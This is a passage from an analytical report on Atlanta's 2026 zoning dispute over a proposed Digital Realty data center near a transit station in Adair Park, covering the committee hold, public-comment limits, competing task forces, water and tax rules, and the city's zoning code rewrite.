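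Press accounts did not give staff's reasons for the change. The most likely explanation is that the new ordinance had conditions and the old one had none. The retail requirement partly addresses staff's 2024 objection about the lack of active uses along the sidewalk, but not their objection that a data center would bring few residents or workers. Staff may have concluded that nobody would build housing there anyway, as the site owner's attorney argued to the board.

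Alex Dileo, an opponent from a neighboring planning unit, told Atlanta Community Press Collective that she had noticed discrepancies between the staff report and Digital Realty's information. She asked several city officials about them and got little response. The article does not specify the discrepancies, so it is unclear whether they could have affected the recommendation.

Reporters did not give the board's reasons either. Much of the hearing was about whether housing was feasible on the site, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Opponents also warned about the precedent an exception would set. Tyrone Clements, who lives nearby in Pittsburgh, said an exception for such a rich company would suggest that the city "cares about having everything for sale." Renee Archyr, another neighbor, asked the board to think about the long run and said there were "a million things better than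 a data center."

Staff and NPU-V disagreed, and the board sided with the neighborhood. The board may have been deferring to NPU-V, but it had also recommended denial in 2024, so it may just not have changed its mind.

| Step | 2024 ordinance | 2026 ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| NPU-V | Against | Against, 105 to 87 |
| Planning staff | Denial | Approval |
| Zoning Review Board | Denial | Denial |
| Zoning Committee | Approved | Held, 6 to 1 |
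| Full council | Filed at Lewis's request | No reported vote |

The committee went against the staff recommendation both times. In 2024 it sent the ordinance to the full council, although the board and two planning units had also advised against it. In 2026 the committee did not move forward, even though staff were in favor. The sponsor's wishes seem to have mattered more than the advice, at least for the timing.

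### The hold

Holding an ordinance in committee delays it without rejecting it, according to Axios. The committee can take the measure up again at a later meeting. Unlike the ordinance that the council filed in 2024, the measure does not have to go back through NPU-V, staff and the board. Several news reports called it "tabled," which here means held.

Both Antonio Lewis, the sponsor, and Digital Realty wanted the delay. Council member Thomas Worthy told the public that the committee was not "shirking our responsibilities" and that it grants such requests from an ordinance's author as a courtesy. Committee chair Mary Norwood said Lewis had given no reason. Lewis told Capital B Atlanta by email that he could not comment while the measure was in the zoning process.

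Digital Realty told the Atlanta newspaper that more time would allow further discussion, and that it would bring the legislation back "at the appropriate time." The newspaper described the company as working to shore up support. The request for a delay suggests that the company doubted it had the votes, since a developer confident of winning would probably have wanted the vote, especially with staff's recommendation.

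More time would help the company only if it changed some minds. The most obvious people to persuade were in the Pittsburgh Neighborhood Association, whose talks with the company had stalled over money. Its treasurer, Tyrone Clemons (Capital B Atlanta's spelling), appears to be the same person who spoke to the board. Clemons said the company wanted to "extract and profit as much as possible." Another few months of talks would be unlikely to win over someone with that view unless the company offered much more than $10 million.

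### Why the expected votes did not happen

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in April that the council was expected to vote in June. The council could not vote that month because it acts on a zoning measure only after the board makes its recommendation, and the board's hearing was on July 9. News reports did not explain why the hearing came so late.

Council member Jason Dozier told West End residents that he expected the council to vote on August 3, according to *July 2026 General Body Mtg. Minutes* (2026), a record of their neighborhood meeting. But the ordinance first had to get out of committee, and the hold prevented that.

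Opponents then prepared for the Zoning Committee's August 10 meeting, which Atlanta Community Press Collective described as the follow-up vote. Capital B Atlanta had reported more cautiously that the hold delayed the measure "at least" until the August meeting, so the committee could decide then or later.

The ordinance most likely remained on hold in committee. News coverage of the council meeting a week later still treated the data center as a pending proposal, and neither an approval nor a denial had been reported by early December. Either way, the ban still applied to the site, so Digital Realty could not build there.

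### The comprehensive plan

Liliana Bakhtiari told the Zoning Committee in July that they would vote against the proposal because it did not match Atlanta's Comprehensive Development Plan. The plan describes how the city wants its land to develop over the long term and guides zoning decisions, but the zoning code determines what an owner may build.

Bakhtiari's argument is therefore a good reason for a council member to vote no, but it probably would not stop the council from voting yes. It would be stronger if Bakhtiari had cited a particular part of the plan, rather than speaking generally of "the direction we're trying to move in" in the interview with Atlanta Community Press Collective. City planners, who know the plan well, recommended approval, so they must have thought either that the project fit the plan or that other considerations outweighed the conflict.

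Still, the neighborhood planning units exist largely to give residents a say in this plan. When staff and residents disagree about what the plan means for a site, the council has some reason to listen to the residents.

Bakhtiari, who was not against data centers in general, considered them "unavoidable" in Georgia because of international competition over artificial intelligence, and thought the council's job was to limit the harm to small communities. They also said they knew of no American example that properly met a community's demands. These views are compatible with opposing a data center on land beside a train station.

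### Who could still speak

Dileo said that under state rules, residents could no longer speak about the ordinance at meetings of the committee or the full council because public comment had ended. She and other opponents now had to rely on council members to ask their questions.

The likely reason is that Georgia law requires a public hearing, with advance notice, before a zoning decision. If a council took more testimony at an ordinary meeting, the losing side could argue that the council had held a second hearing without proper notice. Lewis gave a similar reason for his own silence, writing that his comments "could be seen as a public hearing."

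Residents partly got around the limit. About a dozen spoke against data centers at the August 3 council meeting, according to Rough Draft Atlanta (2026). *Inside Atlanta City Hall* reported that several of them raised pollution and electric bills without naming the project (Abusaid, 2026). Norma Harris, who lives in Lewis's district, asked who was buying the land, how large the development would be and whether it would bring full-time jobs.

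The rule makes sense when a council votes soon after the hearing, but it works badly when the vote is held for a long time. Digital Realty wanted the extra time to "strengthen the proposal," but if the company changed its plan or its benefits offer, residents could not comment on the new version at the meeting where the council voted on it. Residents and the company could still write to council members, but nobody else would hear what either side said. The council could avoid this by sending a substantially changed ordinance back to the board for another hearing.

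### The task force and the mayor's group

At the same August 3 meeting, council member Kelsea Bond and five colleagues introduced a resolution to create a data center task force. The task force would hold at least six meetings and two public hearings, then report to the mayor and council within 90 days.

Bond argued that officials needed to understand data centers before making land-use decisions, and that those decisions should benefit "regular working Atlantans" and not large technology companies, WSB-TV reported. The task force would study how other American cities regulate data centers and how the buildings affect the power grid, water supply, noise, utility customers and the city's tax base.

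These effects reach well beyond Adair Park. Atlanta Realtors' *Atlanta’s Data Center Boom* cites CBRE for about 2,882 MW of data center capacity under construction in the first half of 2026, more than in any other major North American market the firm tracks. The article gives this as the city's total, but CBRE's figures normally cover the whole metropolitan area. Digital Realty's 30 MW would add about 1% to that total. A task force that wanted to protect the region's grid would therefore gain little by refusing this one building, and the case against the building would still rest mostly on the land.

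The council's utilities committee approved a 23-member version of the task force, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Data center task force approved by Atlanta utilities committee*. The resolution then went to the full council on August 17. Just before that meeting, city staff announced that Mayor Dickens was setting up his own data center strategy group.

Council members worried about duplicating work. Alex Wan asked for a pause until someone could reconcile the two proposals, saying he did not want to "reinvent the wheel," Rough Draft Atlanta reported. The council sent Bond's resolution back to committee.

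Wan said the mayor's group had an internal deadline of October 30. If the council had created Bond's task force on August 17, its 90 days would have ended on November 15, only about two weeks later. Membership and public access were more important differences. Bond said the mayor's list included no environmental or public health experts, and wanted the meetings to be public and recorded. An internal group can work more quickly and frankly, but residents who already distrusted the city over Adair Park would have little reason to trust its conclusions.

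Dickens had invited the council to work with city departments on a framework, but twenty months later the council and the departments were starting separate efforts. Neither had publicly reported findings by early December.

Bond's resolution asked for recommendations from a task force, and nothing in the published accounts indicates that it would have kept the Zoning Committee from voting on the Adair Park ordinance in the meantime. Several nearby governments had gone further, with FOX 5 Atlanta reporting pauses on new data centers in DeKalb, Rockdale and Paulding counties.

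### Lewis's proposals on water and taxes

Lewis introduced his own data center rules on August 17. One ordinance would make data centers on the city's water system switch to closed-loop cooling and stop using drinking water for routine cooling, according to 95.5 WSB's *New requirements for data centers in Atlanta being discussed* (2026). It would apply to existing and new data centers. The council sent it to the utilities committee.

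He also proposed ending property tax breaks for data centers, with support from council member Wayne Martin, according to *Atlanta eyes new rules for data centers amid community concerns* (Proctor, 2026). The effect would depend on which bodies the city can bind, since a county authority approved the tax savings for the Edged complex and the exemption for data center equipment is a state one. No vote on either proposal had been reported by early December.

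Digital Realty had already promised closed-loop cooling in Adair Park and said it wanted no tax breaks. Lewis's proposals would therefore cost the project fairly little, and they would let him argue that the city could control data centers without keeping them all away from transit. But the ban on cooling with drinking water is stricter than the closed-loop condition in his zoning ordinance, because a building with a closed loop can still evaporate drinking water to release its heat. The rules for existing buildings could also be expensive for Digital Realty downtown, depending on how it cools 56 Marietta Street.

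### The new zoning code

Atlanta has been rewriting its 1982 zoning ordinance since late 2020, in a project called ATL Zoning 2.0. By November 2025 the city had published a first draft and tested it with dozens of its staff, who made thousands of comments, according to the city's presentation to the Zoning Committee, *The Atlanta Zoning Ordinance Rewrite* (2025). Most people found the new code easier to use, but some definitions and standards were still unclear. A second draft was due on December 19, 2025. Formal introduction, review by the neighborhood planning units, public hearings and a council vote were to follow.

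The council was supposed to consider the new code in the summer of 2026. NPU-B's *2026 July Agenda* (2026) lists a proposal by Martin and Lewis to amend the 1982 ordinance, which suggests that the new code had not yet replaced it. The council does not appear to have adopted the new code by early December.

Matt Garbett, of Adair Park's land use committee, believed the code rewrite gave Digital Realty a deadline, because the new code would rule out a data center on the site. If so, the company would then have to persuade the council to add a use it had just decided to leave out, a much larger request than relaxing the distance rule around stations. An exception passed before the rewrite would have been easier to defend, because the council would have had to either remove it or write it into the new code.

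Garbett's claim about the new code is hard to confirm. The November presentation does not mention data centers or Adair Park. It records complaints that the project would not rezone the city, which suggests that the rewrite was mainly meant to reorganize the rules rather than change what each owner could build. But a new code can still remove a use from a district's list of allowed uses without changing the zoning map.

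The hold makes it less convincing that the company was racing to beat the new code. If it feared losing its chance when the code passed, asking for an open-ended delay in July was a serious risk. But it may have known that the rewrite was running late, or thought that a vote that summer was the bigger risk.
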